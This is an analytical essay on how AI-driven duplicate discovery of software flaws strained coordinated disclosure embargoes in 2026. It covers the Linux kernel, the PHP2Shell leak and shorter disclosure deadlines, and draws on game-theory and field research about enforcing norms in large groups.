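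Ordinary mistakes and impatience have ended other embargoes. Phoenix Technologies published its notice about the LogoFAIL flaws on 28 November 2023, eight days early, and later withdrew it. The programmer Unangst suggests that keeping a secret is uncomfortable, so people under embargo are too ready to see signs that it is already out, which would free them to speak.

The embargo on KRACK, a 2017 flaw in the encryption that protects Wi-Fi, failed in a different way. Mathy Vanhoef, who discovered the flaw, told the developers of OpenBSD, a free operating system, about it in July. They objected to holding back a finished fix for weeks, and he let them release it quietly at the end of August. Other vendors were not ready, and the details did not come out until October. Jericho counts this as a broken embargo, although OpenBSD had Vanhoef's permission. Vanhoef later called his decision a mistake,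 because anyone studying the fix might have worked out the flaw.

As a result, Vanhoef decided to tell OpenBSD's developers about future flaws only near the end of an embargo. Manion confirms that coordinators sometimes leave out vendors they cannot trust to wait. This sanction works because vendors rely on others to tell them about new flaws, so it would not work on someone who finds flaws alone.

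## What happened to disclosure norms when AI let many people find the same flaws?

By the spring of 2026, AI models could search a program's code for serious flaws, so far more people could find them. Many of these people ran similar models on the same popular programs, so they often found the same flaws. Within months, the system of private reports and embargoes that researchers had built since 2000 was under strain.

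### Duplicate reports in April

Some of the earliest warnings came from maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read. On 28 April, Jeremy Stanley asked the oss-security mailing list, where developers discuss flaws in public, whether embargoes were still worth the trouble. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using large language models (LLMs). He was tempted to assume that anyone could find a flaw an LLM had found, and to stop handling such flaws in secret.

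Stanley also worried that AI companies train new models on what their users type. A maintainer who asked a chatbot to help with a secret patch might reveal the flaw to the chatbot's later users. He expected some delay before a model could repeat what it had learned, but still thought maintainers should write patches and announcements without AI during an embargo.

Jacob Bachmeyer replied that people should treat flaws found by an LLM as already public, because someone else who asked a similar question would get a similar answer. Clemens Lang had seen several independent groups report the same flaw before its embargo ended. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer of the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), wrote in the same thread that duplicate reports were arriving even faster, within the few days it took to accept a fix (Greg KH, 2026).

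Duplicate reports filed only days apart probably come from people using similar models to check the same code. Training on users' conversations is a less likely cause, since companies usually take months to train and release a new model.

On 20 May, Coopersmith (2026) returned to *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* and listed other maintainers who seemed to agree with Stanley, including the developers of the kernel and of three DNS servers. One of those servers was BIND, which had been at the centre of Dan Kaminsky's embargo in 2008.

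These are maintainers' impressions, and nobody in the thread counted how many flaws had more than one finder. Maintainers also hear only from people who report what they find. But if the impressions are right, many more flaws could become public even when most finders follow the norm. Assume each finder has a 95% chance of following it and otherwise publishes only when they think it would do good. Going from four finders per flaw to 100 then raises the share of mildly harmful flaws that become public from about 3% to about 55%.

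Duplicates also make long embargoes riskier. Suppose other people find a given flaw at random, on average once every M days. The chance that at least one of them finds it during an embargo of T days is:

1 − e^(−T/M)

If rediscovery takes ten years on average, the chance that someone else finds a flaw during a 90-day embargo is about 2%. If it takes 30 days on average, the chance is 95% for a 90-day embargo, 63% for a 30-day one and 21% for a 7-day one. A shorter embargo helps, but even a month is long if others find the same flaw within days. Not every rediscovery does harm, because the second finder may also report the flaw privately. The danger depends mostly on how soon an attacker finds it, and nobody has good figures for that.

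### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

Several serious flaws in the Linux kernel became public that spring. According to Jericho, they were easy to exploit and affected many versions. Most people get Linux from a distribution such as Debian or Ubuntu, which packages the kernel with other software and delivers the updates. The distributions received no advance notice of a flaw called Copy Fail, so they had to start preparing updates when attackers could already read about it.

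The kernel's reporting process makes this kind of omission easy. Its security team concentrates on fixing bugs and leaves coordination with the distributions to a separate private mailing list, linux-distros. According to *Security bugs*, the Linux kernel's instructions for reporting flaws, people should not write to that list until the kernel's developers have accepted a fix. Someone new to the process could easily report a flaw, see it fixed and never learn that they also needed to notify linux-distros.

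Dirty Frag did have an embargo. Hyunwoo Kim found the flaw and reported it to the kernel's security team, but a fix appeared in the public source code before the embargo ended. Brad Spengler, who often looks for security fixes among the kernel's changes, linked to the fix on Twitter without comment, which his readers usually take to mean that a change fixes a vulnerability.

A researcher called _SiCk saw the change, worked out the flaw and wrote a working exploit. _SiCk published on 7 May, five days before the embargo was due to end, under the name "Copy Fail 2", so some people briefly thought it was a different flaw. Kim said the embargo had been broken and posted technical details and his own exploit.

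Neither _SiCk nor Spengler had promised to keep the secret, and _SiCk had no inside information. Halvar Flake was in the same position when he guessed Kaminsky's DNS flaw in 2008. Someone could have warned the distributions about Copy Fail, but more warnings would not have stopped an outsider from reading the public fix for Dirty Frag.

People were watching open-source projects for unannounced security fixes long before AI. Jericho estimates that hundreds of researchers, and probably thousands, do this, but AI has made the work much faster. Natalie Silvanovich of Google's Project Zero thinks it is now a reasonable, though inexact, assumption that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as its patch appears. Silvanovich (2026) adds in *Policy and Disclosure* that keeping the details private after that point can give users a false sense of secrecy.

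### Are flaws found with AI already public?

In early May, the kernel developer Willy Tarreau proposed new wording to keep ordinary bugs off the private security list. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wanted to go further and treat every security bug found with AI as public. He said a bug found with fairly standard AI tools is "pretty much by definition" not secret (quoted in a reply by Peisach, 2026, *Documentation*). He made an exception for discoveries that needed special hardware or the resources of a state.

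Kroah-Hartman agreed, citing two months of duplicate reports. He thought the kernel's normal public process could handle the volume, especially when a report came with a fix. Torvalds also complained that duplicates had made the security list "almost completely unmanageable", as quoted in heise's *Linus Torvalds*.

Under the resulting rule, anyone who used AI to identify a kernel bug must treat it as public. The reporter describes the bug openly but withholds the reproducer, the program or steps that trigger it. Maintainers can ask for the reproducer privately. The kernel's developers explain that several researchers tend to find such bugs around the same time, often on the same day. They also prefer to handle most bugs in public because more people can then look for the best fix.

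Joshua Peisach objected that a bug anyone could find is different from a bug people know about. Any flaw in open-source code can be found with or without AI, so by Torvalds's logic all of them were already public. Peisach compared a flaw to a needle in a haystack. An LLM makes the needle easier to find, but someone still has to look. Once a report is public, everyone knows where the needle is. He noted that Dirty Frag had its own website and was attracting attention before it had a patch or an official identifier. He also asked whether the rule could be temporary, since a program contains a finite number of bugs.

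A test by the security company Aisle gives Peisach some support. Aisle took flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had found, cut out the relevant code and showed it to small, cheap models. All eight models detected the best-known flaw, including one that costs about 11 cents per million tokens (short pieces of text). Jericho uses the test to argue that anyone willing to spend some money could do the same. But Aisle had already told the models where to look, which may be most of the work, and a public report gives attackers the same help.

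Torvalds's argument is stronger for flaws that people rediscover within days than for a flaw that only one person would have found that year. When rediscovery is that quick, secrecy protects users only briefly and makes the fix slower to write. A finder usually can't tell which kind of flaw they have, and the same rule applies to both. Keeping the reproducer private is also odd if AI made the bug easy to find, since AI tools can often write reproducers too, according to the kernel's own instructions. Withholding it still slows attackers a little.

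The rule depends on people saying that they used AI. They can leave that out if they want private handling, or cite the rule and publish at once if they want attention.

The developers also wrote part of the page for AI assistants. They ask reporters to have their assistant read it before looking for bugs, and they then require the assistant to check that the bug is real, write a fix and identify the right maintainers. A newcomer who doesn't know the kernel's customs might follow them through the assistant, if either of them finds the page.

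### PHP2Shell: ten weeks of secrecy and one bad day

The largest test of disclosure norms came in October and involved two flaws in the programming language PHP. Together known as PHP2Shell, they could let a stranger run code on a server. More than 70% of websites use PHP, according to an estimate Greig (2026) cites in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*.

The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays several of PHP's developers, gives the fullest account in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). A developer had noticed signs of one flaw in 2024, but nobody found a practical way to attack it. The security team drew up several fixes, each with a serious drawback. The team, which worked by consensus, could not choose between them and repeatedly stopped and restarted the work. The Foundation called the delay "a structural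 failure".

On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began an audit of PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported a way to run code remotely, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. The security company Wiz reported further ways to attack it on 24 August, and OpenAI reported more on 18 September.

Fixing PHP took a lot of coordination because the project publishes source code, while most users get PHP from Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat or ready-made server images. Volker Dusch of the PHP Foundation described the work in an interview summarised in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026). The team helped coordinate fixes even for versions PHP no longer supports. It also worked with companies such as Cloudflare so that their filters could block attacks on sites that had not yet updated.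 OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts that the PHP team didn't know. Nils Adermann, a Foundation board member, said close to 100 vendors were eventually working under the embargo (quoted in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, Barnes, 2026).

The plan was to release everything on 22 October. On the 16th, one of the original researchers told Chainguard, a company that supplies secure software images, that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says his team independently found the flaw that night, using its own tools and a leading AI model with a basic prompt. The next day Chainguard received the full details and joined the testing. Moussouris comments that giving a skilled person a hint amounts to disclosing the flaw.

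News of the flaws began to leak at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, when their official identifiers spread online. Threat Landscape's *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026) traces the first public mention to a post on the forum Hacker News by a user called petecooper, who cited a "reliable source". The security firm watchTowr then publicly confirmed the flaws were real. No technical details had leaked yet, and the rumour overstated the severity score as 10.0 rather than 9.2, as Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure*.

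The PHP team brought the release forward by one day. It did not release immediately because distributors were still packaging the fix, and many users would have had no easy way to install it. At around 20:00, Calif mistakenly posted a video of its attack working against real targets. Calif deleted it, but copies spread and, according to the Foundation, helped people develop exploits faster.

At 07:41 UTC on 21 October, Chainguard published images containing the fix, more than six hours before the coordinated release at 14:00. Attackers could study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day.

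### Had attacks already begun?

Lorenc says he released the fix early because attackers were already using the flaws. By his account, several security vendors in the embargo group had confirmed exploits "in the wild" by the night of 20 October. His other reasons are that Chainguard had found the flaw easily and that much was already public. He says disclosure guidelines allow early release once there is evidence of exploitation. He also says that he notified the group immediately and that anyone could use the fixed images, not only Chainguard's customers.

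Adermann denies the central claim. He says the group's messages described only people probing and trying to exploit the flaws, and that nobody had reported a successful attack by the time of the release. He also says Chainguard acted without communicating with the PHP team. Barnes notes that neither man says exactly who was told, or when.

There is other evidence that people were attempting attacks. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the patches, which would be three days before the identifiers leaked. If that timing is right, someone outside the group may have learned of the flaw or found it independently. But the report of an attempt does not show that an attack succeeded. The Foundation examined several of the exploits circulating on 20 October and found none that worked.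 Dusch found that some of those in screenshots on social media worked only against specially modified software.

The Foundation seems to have the better case on the facts, though a successful attack could have gone unnoticed. The two sides also disagreed about what should end an embargo. Barnes, who thinks Lorenc made a bad call, argues that if probing were enough to end one, no embargo could last, because someone is always probing. A confirmed attack on real users would be a clearer test, but waiting for confirmation could leave people exposed.

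Even if attackers had started, one supplier's early release protected only a minority. Anyone could download Chainguard's images, but a site that got PHP from Debian could not easily switch suppliers in six hours. Its owners needed Debian's package, which was not yet out.

The episode resembles the unilateralist's curse. Lorenc seems to have acted in good faith, while nearly 100 vendors held back. In a group that large, a single member who decides that an exception applies can break the embargo. Adermann says the embargo's organisers reviewed it repeatedly as new information came in. A deference norm would have required Lorenc to accept their decision, even if he was sure they were wrong.

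### Shorter deadlines

Two of the best-known flaw finders shortened their disclosure deadlines the following month. On 13 November, Project Zero replaced its 90+30 policy with "Full X", under which it publishes a flaw's details X days after reporting it, whether or not there is a patch. X is now 90 and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

The change ends both the 30 days for installing a patch and the 14-day extension. For the moment, vendors who patch early get somewhat more secrecy. If a patch comes out on day 47, Project Zero now publishes on day 90 instead of day 77. A vendor who patches on day 90 gets no extra time.

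Silvanovich gives practical reasons for a fixed date as well as the risk of rediscovery. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. It no longer has time to discuss with each vendor whether a flaw is really fixed or deserves an extension, and a fixed date avoids those discussions. The team still publishes after seven days if attackers are using a flaw, and it can make exceptions to prevent widespread harm. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* lists five such exceptions in 12 years.

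The team is phasing in the change because vendors warned that a sudden cut would expose users to flaws with no fix. The vendors also feared that Project Zero's reports would displace more serious ones from others, and that companies unable to meet the deadline might stop trying.

Anthropic, whose models have found thousands of flaws, announced its own cut three days later. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says the limit will fall from 90 days to 30 for high- or critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest. Zorz's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) gives the same main reason for the cut as Silvanovich, that AI makes rediscovery more likely.

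A Chinese news report, IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), sets out more of the terms:

- The new limits apply to flaws that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027.
- If a maintainer does not respond within 15 days, down from 30, Anthropic will bring in an outside coordinator.
- Flaws that attackers are already using keep their seven-day limit.
- Anthropic will negotiate more time for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require changes to a technical standard.
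- Serious flaws already past the old 90-day limit get another 30 days. Anthropic will start publishing those that remain unfixed from 1 January.

The two policies differ on whether to give users time after a patch before publishing full technical details. Anthropic will still wait 30 days, down from 45. Project Zero has dropped its waiting period because it thinks attackers can learn what they need from the patch itself. If Silvanovich is right about how quickly attackers can do this, Anthropic's wait mainly protects users from less capable attackers, who would benefit from a written explanation.

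They also disagree about whether serious flaws should have shorter deadlines. Silvanovich argues that a flaw's severity affects how much harm it does but not how likely attackers are to find it, so Project Zero sets the same deadline regardless of severity. Anthropic sets a shorter deadline for serious flaws, which helps maintainers decide what to fix first when they can't fix everything at once.

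PHP2Shell shows how demanding the new limits are. The Foundation made the fix its top priority on 11 August and assigned several paid developers to it full time, who eventually worked through weekends and around the clock. The patches came out 71 days after the first reports. A strict 30-day limit would have made the details public on 10 September, and a strict 60-day limit on 10 October, both before the coordinated fix. The finders could have made an exception for such a serious flaw, and the case suggests that some exceptions will be necessary.

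Most projects have far fewer people. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) offers a sample reply for spare-time maintainers and suggests they might ask for up to two weeks for a first assessment, which is nearly half of a 30-day limit. By late November, Anthropic had identified 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and confirmed patches for 629 of them, or about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Some of the rest may still be unchecked or unreported. But if finders publish faster than maintainers can write patches, shorter deadlines will leave more users exposed.

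### Has secrecy lost its value?

Jericho wrote that embargoes "are dead" because AI tools will lead more people to the same flaws and one of them will eventually publish or attack. The PHP case only partly supports this. At least three organisations had found the underlying problem, but there was no known public leak for 70 days. During that time, developers wrote a difficult fix, distributors began packaging it and filtering companies prepared their defences. If Calif had published in August, none of this would have been ready.

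The value of secrecy varies from flaw to flaw. The kernel's developers see many bugs that several people find within days, and keeping those secret for a month would probably achieve little. But in PHP, developers suspected a problem for two years before anyone showed how to exploit it, and then two groups reported it on the same day. Models may have just become good enough to find the attack, or both groups may have just started looking. Either way, several people may find a flaw at about the same time, so two years without a report do not mean that it will stay hidden for another month.

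Silvanovich thinks the benefits of delay are shrinking but still worth something in the short term, which is why Project Zero is taking over a year to shorten its delay to 30 days.

Moussouris sees PHP2Shell as an old problem with AI added. The same things had gone wrong with Kaminsky's DNS flaw, which also involved many companies and an accidental post. She thinks the main difficulty is the number of parties, because each new finder joins an embargo that can never include everyone and makes a leak more likely. AI increases the number of finders. On this view, disclosure needs better coordination, and shorter deadlines address only part of the problem.

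### Which failures could a stronger community prevent?

The events of 2026 had at least four causes: people found the same flaws independently, others inferred flaws from the fixes, newcomers did not know the norms, and a member deliberately broke them. Calif's video was an ordinary mistake, and such mistakes become more likely as more people know a secret.

A close community has the best chance of preventing *deliberate breach*. Chainguard has a reputation to protect, and coordinators can withhold early patches from it, as Mathy Vanhoef decided to do with OpenBSD after 2017. Lorenc stood by his decision but apologised for the stress it had caused PHP's maintainers, so he did care what they thought. But if a company can find a flaw overnight from a hint, early notice is less useful to it, and losing that notice is a weaker threat. In this case, though, Chainguard did use the patch that the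 PHP team had shared.

Newcomers who don't know the norms need information more than pressure. According to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, the forum user petecooper apologised, took full responsibility, and said they had wanted to alert other people who follow PHP's releases. They did not know about the embargo and said their contact had told them there wasn't one. Someone like this would probably have waited if they had known.

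A clear warning attached to the information might have helped. The PHP Foundation warns maintainers that even GitHub's tool for private vulnerability reports has no field for an embargo or disclosure date. The people involved have to agree on a date themselves and pass it on. But petecooper's source learned about the flaws from somewhere, so part of the failure probably lies with someone who knew about the embargo, or someone close to them.

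Experts can do less about *inference from fixes*, because they cannot stop strangers from reading public code. They can keep a fix private until release day, or disguise what it does, as the DNS engineers did in 2008. Both methods conflict with the open review that kernel developers value. Neither works for long once users have the patch, and users are then safer if they install it quickly, whatever researchers have agreed.

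When everyone has access to the code and the models, a community cannot prevent *parallel discovery* and can only influence what finders do next. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all reported the PHP flaws privately, so having several finders did not by itself end the embargo. But all three were established organisations that knew whom to contact and had reputations to lose. An outsider who finds the next flaw with the same model may not know that anyone expects them to wait before publishing, and an attacker who finds it will not report it.

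## What do membership, reputation and contact do, and do they weaken with size?

The three organisations that privately reported the PHP flaws all belonged to the security community, had reputations there and knew whom to contact. These advantages usually occur together, but they affect a person at different times.

*Membership* determines who hears of a norm and who can lose their place in the group for breaking it. Biologists learned of the 1974 letter from journals and meetings they already followed. The forum user petecooper was not in the PHP embargo group, so they had not heard of the embargo, and nobody could exclude them afterwards.

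A person who breaches a norm suffers later through a damaged *reputation*, as Martin Cline did after his unauthorised experiment on two patients. Such a penalty restrains only people who expect it.

*Contact* can work before anyone acts. For example, Robert Pollack telephoned Paul Berg while Berg's cancer virus experiment was still a plan. A conversation can supply a missing fact, build enough trust for people to share a secret, and give someone a chance to object in time. Contact may still fail, as it did with He Jiankui.

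### When does a selfish person hold back?

Consider someone who cares only about their own interests. They hold back when:

gain from acting < chance that others identify them × loss that follows

Reputation affects some people's choices more than others'. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the head of a well-known laboratory could gain a career advantage worth $50,000 by running a forbidden experiment first. Colleagues have a 60% chance of finding out, and the lost grants and standing would cost $500,000. The expected loss is $300,000, six times the gain, so the laboratory head waits. The gain would exceed the expected loss only if the chance of discovery fell below 10%.

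Suppose an anonymous user finds a software flaw, and the attention from posting it is worth $500 to them. There is a 1% chance that anyone will connect the post to them, which would cost them $5,000 in closed accounts and embarrassment. The expected loss is $50, so they post. If the chance of being identified were 60%, the expected loss would be $3,000 and they would wait. At a 1% chance, the penalty would have to exceed $50,000 to deter them, and they have no grant or position in the field to lose.

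A million people who faced the laboratory head's odds would each have the same reason to wait. Group size affects this condition only if it changes the gain, the chance of identification or the loss. It might change all three, since a bigger audience offers more fame, one breach among many is easier to miss, and everyone can leave the punishing to someone else.

Most people also have moral motives. Someone who would feel guilty about breaking a norm has a further reason to keep it, even if nobody would find out. The anonymous user above would hold back if they would give up more than $450 to avoid that guilt. But a well-meaning person also counts the good they expect to do by breaking the norm. Someone who believes that publishing a flaw will protect thousands of people may feel obliged to publish it. Concern for others can therefore lead people to keep a norm or to break it, and only respect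 for the group's decision reliably favours restraint.

### Does one person's restraint matter in a large group?

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson gave the classic argument that large groups cooperate badly. He was writing about collective goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they helped provide them. In a small group, one member may gain so much from the good that they would provide it alone. In a somewhat larger group nobody would, but members still notice who is shirking and respond. In a very large group, one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference. Olson concluded that self-interested members of such a group contribute only if they are compelled to or have a *selective incentive*, a reward or penalty that depends on whether they contribute.

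Restraint is an unusual collective good, because one person's contribution can decide whether the group gets it. If everyone else is keeping a secret, the one remaining person who knows it decides whether it stays secret. Olson's free-rider problem returns when people expect someone else to talk, because they then expect their own silence to make no difference.

Suppose each other member of a group has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking the norm. In a group of 150, there is an 86% chance that everyone else holds back, so your own restraint matters. In a group of 10,000, the chance is about one in 22,000. Members of the larger group can reasonably tell themselves that the secret will come out anyway, so they may as well get the credit. Size weakens restraint here even if everyone is known by name. The excuse is more convincing when AI helps many people find the same flaw within days.

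### Can strangers punish one another?

Selective incentives seem to require that people know who did what, but in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori (1992) found a case in which a community sustains cooperation even though each member knows only their own experience.

Kandori's result concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, both get 20 cents if they cooperate and 10 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 30 and the other gets nothing. Strangers who cannot recognise one another play this game in random pairs, round after round. Each player cooperates until a partner defects against them, and from then on defects against everybody. Defection therefore spreads through the group, and the first player to defect eventually loses more than they gained, so everyone has a reason to keep cooperating.

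The conditions are strict. People must care enough about later rounds, and anyone who meets a cheat must be willing to start defecting too, even while most of the group is still cooperating. Punishment also takes longer in a larger group. The number of defectors can at most double each round, so defection needs at least four rounds to reach everyone in a group of 14 and at least 20 to reach a million. If the game has a 90% chance of continuing after each round, it has only a 12% chance of lasting 20 more, so a cheat in the larger group would probably get away with it. Duffy and Xie (2016), in *Group Size and Cooperation among Strangers*, note that Kandori's norm becomes harder to sustain as the population grows, and impossible in the limit.

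Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, showed that cooperation among anonymous, randomly matched players needs less patience than people had thought and can survive occasional mistakes. In one version, a random public signal tells everyone when to stop punishing and start cooperating again. But Ellison warned that a single player who always defected would break the arrangement.

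Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, proved a formal version of that warning. If players are anonymous and an unpredictable number of them always defect, cooperation in this game becomes impossible as the group grows, however patient everyone else is. When one more person starts to defect, the group looks almost the same as if it had always had one more constant defector. The others can hardly respond to such a small change, so the person gains by defecting.

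Contagious punishment would be a bad way to protect a dangerous secret, because researchers who answered one reckless publication with more of their own would do the damage the norm is supposed to prevent. They need a penalty that falls on the person responsible, so they must know who that is.

News of a breach has to reach the people who might punish it, so names alone are not enough. A draft of the same work, *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020), compares groups whose members can recognise one another. If members cannot talk, the patience needed for cooperation grows at least with the square root of the group's size. If partners can swap blacklists of known cheats before they play, it grows only with the logarithm. Going from 150 people to a million multiplies the square root by about 82 but does not even triple the logarithm. Gossip therefore works well in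 large groups if people can recognise the person it is about.

The penalty also has to hurt the cheater more than it hurts everyone else. Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (2022) models a large group whose members can voluntarily pay for something that benefits everyone, though a few never do. Cooperation fails even if members can send money to those who contribute, but it can succeed if they can fine those who don't. Members fund the rewards themselves in this model, so the result doesn't rule out bug bounties, which a vendor pays.

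Large groups can sustain cooperation if they monitor people individually. The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-backed cartel of more than 7,000 producers, monitors their sales and can fine rule-breakers, impound their syrup and ultimately seize their farms. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, use this example to show what large-scale cooperation usually requires. They prove that when people sometimes make mistakes, the information needed to sustain cooperation grows in proportion to the number of people. Random audits of individuals come close to the best use of limited information. Punishing the whole group for a bad result is practically hopeless, because one person's behaviour rarely determines whether the group is punished.

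Anonymous users can also escape their records. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2025) studied strangers who can add or remove entries in their own histories, and found that those who expect to be around long enough almost never cooperate. Anonymous users can erase their histories in much the same way by opening a new account after each breach.

### What happens when people play these games?

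These theorems describe what rational players could do, and people might do better or worse. *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction* (Duffy and Ochs, 2008) tested Kandori's idea on 344 students at the University of Pittsburgh, using the payoffs and the 90% chance of continuing described above. In some sessions each student kept the same partner throughout a game, while in others a computer picked a new partner every round. In theory, full cooperation was possible in both.

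| People in the session | Cooperation with the same partner | Cooperation with random partners |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 55% (63% in the second half) | 7.5% (4.5% in the second half) |
| 6 | 51% (63% in the second half) | 15% (12% in the second half) |

Students in fixed pairs and students in random pairs started out about equally cooperative, but a gap opened as they gained experience. When a group that had learned to cooperate in fixed pairs switched to random pairs, cooperation collapsed almost at once. Telling students what their new partner had done in the previous round raised cooperation only to 17%, and that increase could be due to chance. The difference between groups of 6 and 14 could also be due to chance, since there were only three or four sessions of each kind.

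Students with fixed partners also never learned whom they were playing, only that it was the same person each time. Playing the same partner again therefore mattered far more than group size, at least in groups this small.

In *Cooperation among strangers under the shadow of the future*, Camera and Casari found that people could sustain cooperation even in anonymous settings, and that some forms of monitoring and punishment helped.

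Other experiments tried to isolate the effect of group size. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, put people in groups of two to nine and kept the main payoffs the same, so that cooperation was equally sustainable in theory. Larger groups still cooperated less. They attribute this to uncertainty, because a player in a larger group has more people to be unsure about. Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2013), in *Money and Trust Among Strangers*, also saw cooperation fall in larger groups, although monitoring and payoffs stayed the same. It stopped falling when players could hand over worthless tokens in return for help. With a token, a stranger can show that they have helped someone before without revealing who they are.

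*Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* reports that people who played a game only once cooperated less in groups of eleven than in pairs. Reputation cannot explain the difference, because the players were not going to meet again. *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes* suggests psychological reasons, including that people in larger groups are less sure what others will do and less confident that a joint effort will succeed.

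But cooperation sometimes holds steady or rises as groups get larger. Duffy and Xie kept a population of 12 and varied how many played together each round. Groups of six cooperated more than pairs, probably because each defection had more witnesses and its consequences spread faster. Artinger and Vulkan (2016), in *Does Group Size Matter for Behavior in Online Trust Dilemmas?*, found about the same level of cooperation in online groups of 4 to 100. Martínez-Martínez and Normann review an experiment with 1,110 people in groups of 10, 40 and 100, in which the larger groups contributed more.

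The effect of group size alone seems modest and depends on the payoffs and on who can see what, while the effect of losing a lasting relationship is very large. But nobody has run these games with close to a million players, and the games measure average cooperation, which is a poor guide to whether a group can keep a secret that any one member can reveal.

### Maghribi traders and diamond dealers

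Merchants have had the same problem with real money. In the eleventh century, Jewish traders from the Maghreb, in North Africa, sent goods around the Mediterranean and relied on agents abroad who could easily have stolen from them. Using the traders' letters, which survived in a Cairo synagogue storeroom, the economic historian Avner Greif argued in 1989 that they formed a coalition whose members hired only each other as agents and all refused to deal with anyone who cheated one of them. In his best-known case, merchants as far away as Sicily stopped doing business with an agent in Jerusalem after hearing that he had embezzled a trader's money.

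Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie disputed this in 2012, arguing that none of Greif's examples showed that a coalition had existed, that the traders also did business with outsiders, and that they used courts to enforce agreements. Greif replied that many of the court cases they cited had nothing to do with long-distance trade, where he thought the law played only a marginal part. Both sides accept that traders used informal pressure, but they disagree about whether a whole community punished cheats, so the Maghribi traders can't be taken as proof that reputation can replace law. Even if Greif is right, the system depended on merchants writing to one another about people they could name. Duffy and Ochs think their own results support the view that such trade needed a way to make reputations public.

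The evidence is better for New York's diamond dealers, whom the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein studied in *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992). Dealers handed over valuable stones on a handshake. Their club had about 2,000 members, who agreed to take disputes to its own arbitrators instead of the courts. If a member ignored a ruling, the club posted their picture in its trading hall and informed diamond exchanges around the world, and a dealer whom nobody trusted could hardly stay in business.

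The club had two thousand members, far more than anyone can know well, so it used a noticeboard to partly replace personal acquaintance. But it chose its members and knew their faces, and a court could enforce its arbitrators' rulings if shame wasn't enough to make members comply. It also controlled access to a market its members needed. Nobody has to join a club to use an AI model at home, and losing access to one model has little effect on someone who can download another.

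### Small groups inside larger ones

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom looked for similar arrangements among farmers and fishers who shared water, pasture or fishing grounds. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she identified eight design principles that long-lasting arrangements tended to share:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
- The rules suit local conditions, and what people contribute roughly matches what they receive.
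- Most people who have to follow the rules can help change them.
- The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and rise for serious or repeated breaches.
- People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government lets users organise themselves.
- In larger systems, small groups nest inside larger ones.

The irrigated plain around Valencia in Spain is one of her examples of nesting. Farmers on each of seven canals ran their own affairs and chose an official to represent them. The seven officials met weekly as a water court. A farmer who took water out of turn had to face neighbours who could see him do it. Only the officials had to deal regularly with the other canals.

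Nesting small groups inside larger ones addresses the problem of contact. Someone who knows 150 people can know everyone in a field of that size, but only about 0.015% of a group of a million. A million people could, however, form about 6,700 groups of 150. Representatives of those groups could form 45 groups, whose own representatives would fit in one room. Olson also thought that large organisations could work as federations of small groups. Sugaya and Wolitzky's draft gives another reason to keep groups small, which is that they are less likely to include someone who always defects. If one person in 1,000 always defects, the best group size in their model is on the order of 1,000.

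Dividing people into groups is a weaker answer when one breach is enough, because a secret shared by thousands of groups would probably leak even if each group were fairly reliable. Farmers could start with small penalties because taking water out of turn once did limited harm. The same penalties would come too late to prevent the harm once someone had published a dangerous method. Ostrom's principles therefore suit harms that build up, such as a flood of careless bug reports, better than they suit keeping secrets.

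They also assume a boundary between a group's members and everyone else. A farmer has land on a particular canal, while an AI user may find a flaw in PHP one evening and never look at the language again. That user belongs to no group until they could do harm, and nobody else knows that they have joined one.

### Can people follow a norm they never see others follow?

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that a social norm depends on what people expect of one another. In her account, people prefer to follow a norm if they expect enough others to follow it and believe that enough others expect them to follow it too, perhaps with a penalty if they don't. Someone who would hold back regardless of what others did or thought is following a personal moral rule instead.

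In three extra sessions, Duffy and Ochs asked 42 students how many of the 13 others would have to cooperate before they would too. A third said they would never cooperate, and nearly all the rest named a minimum, which averaged about eight. When the students then played with random partners, even those who had named a minimum cooperated only 6.5% of the time. Most of the students were willing to cooperate if enough others did, but they did not expect that many to.

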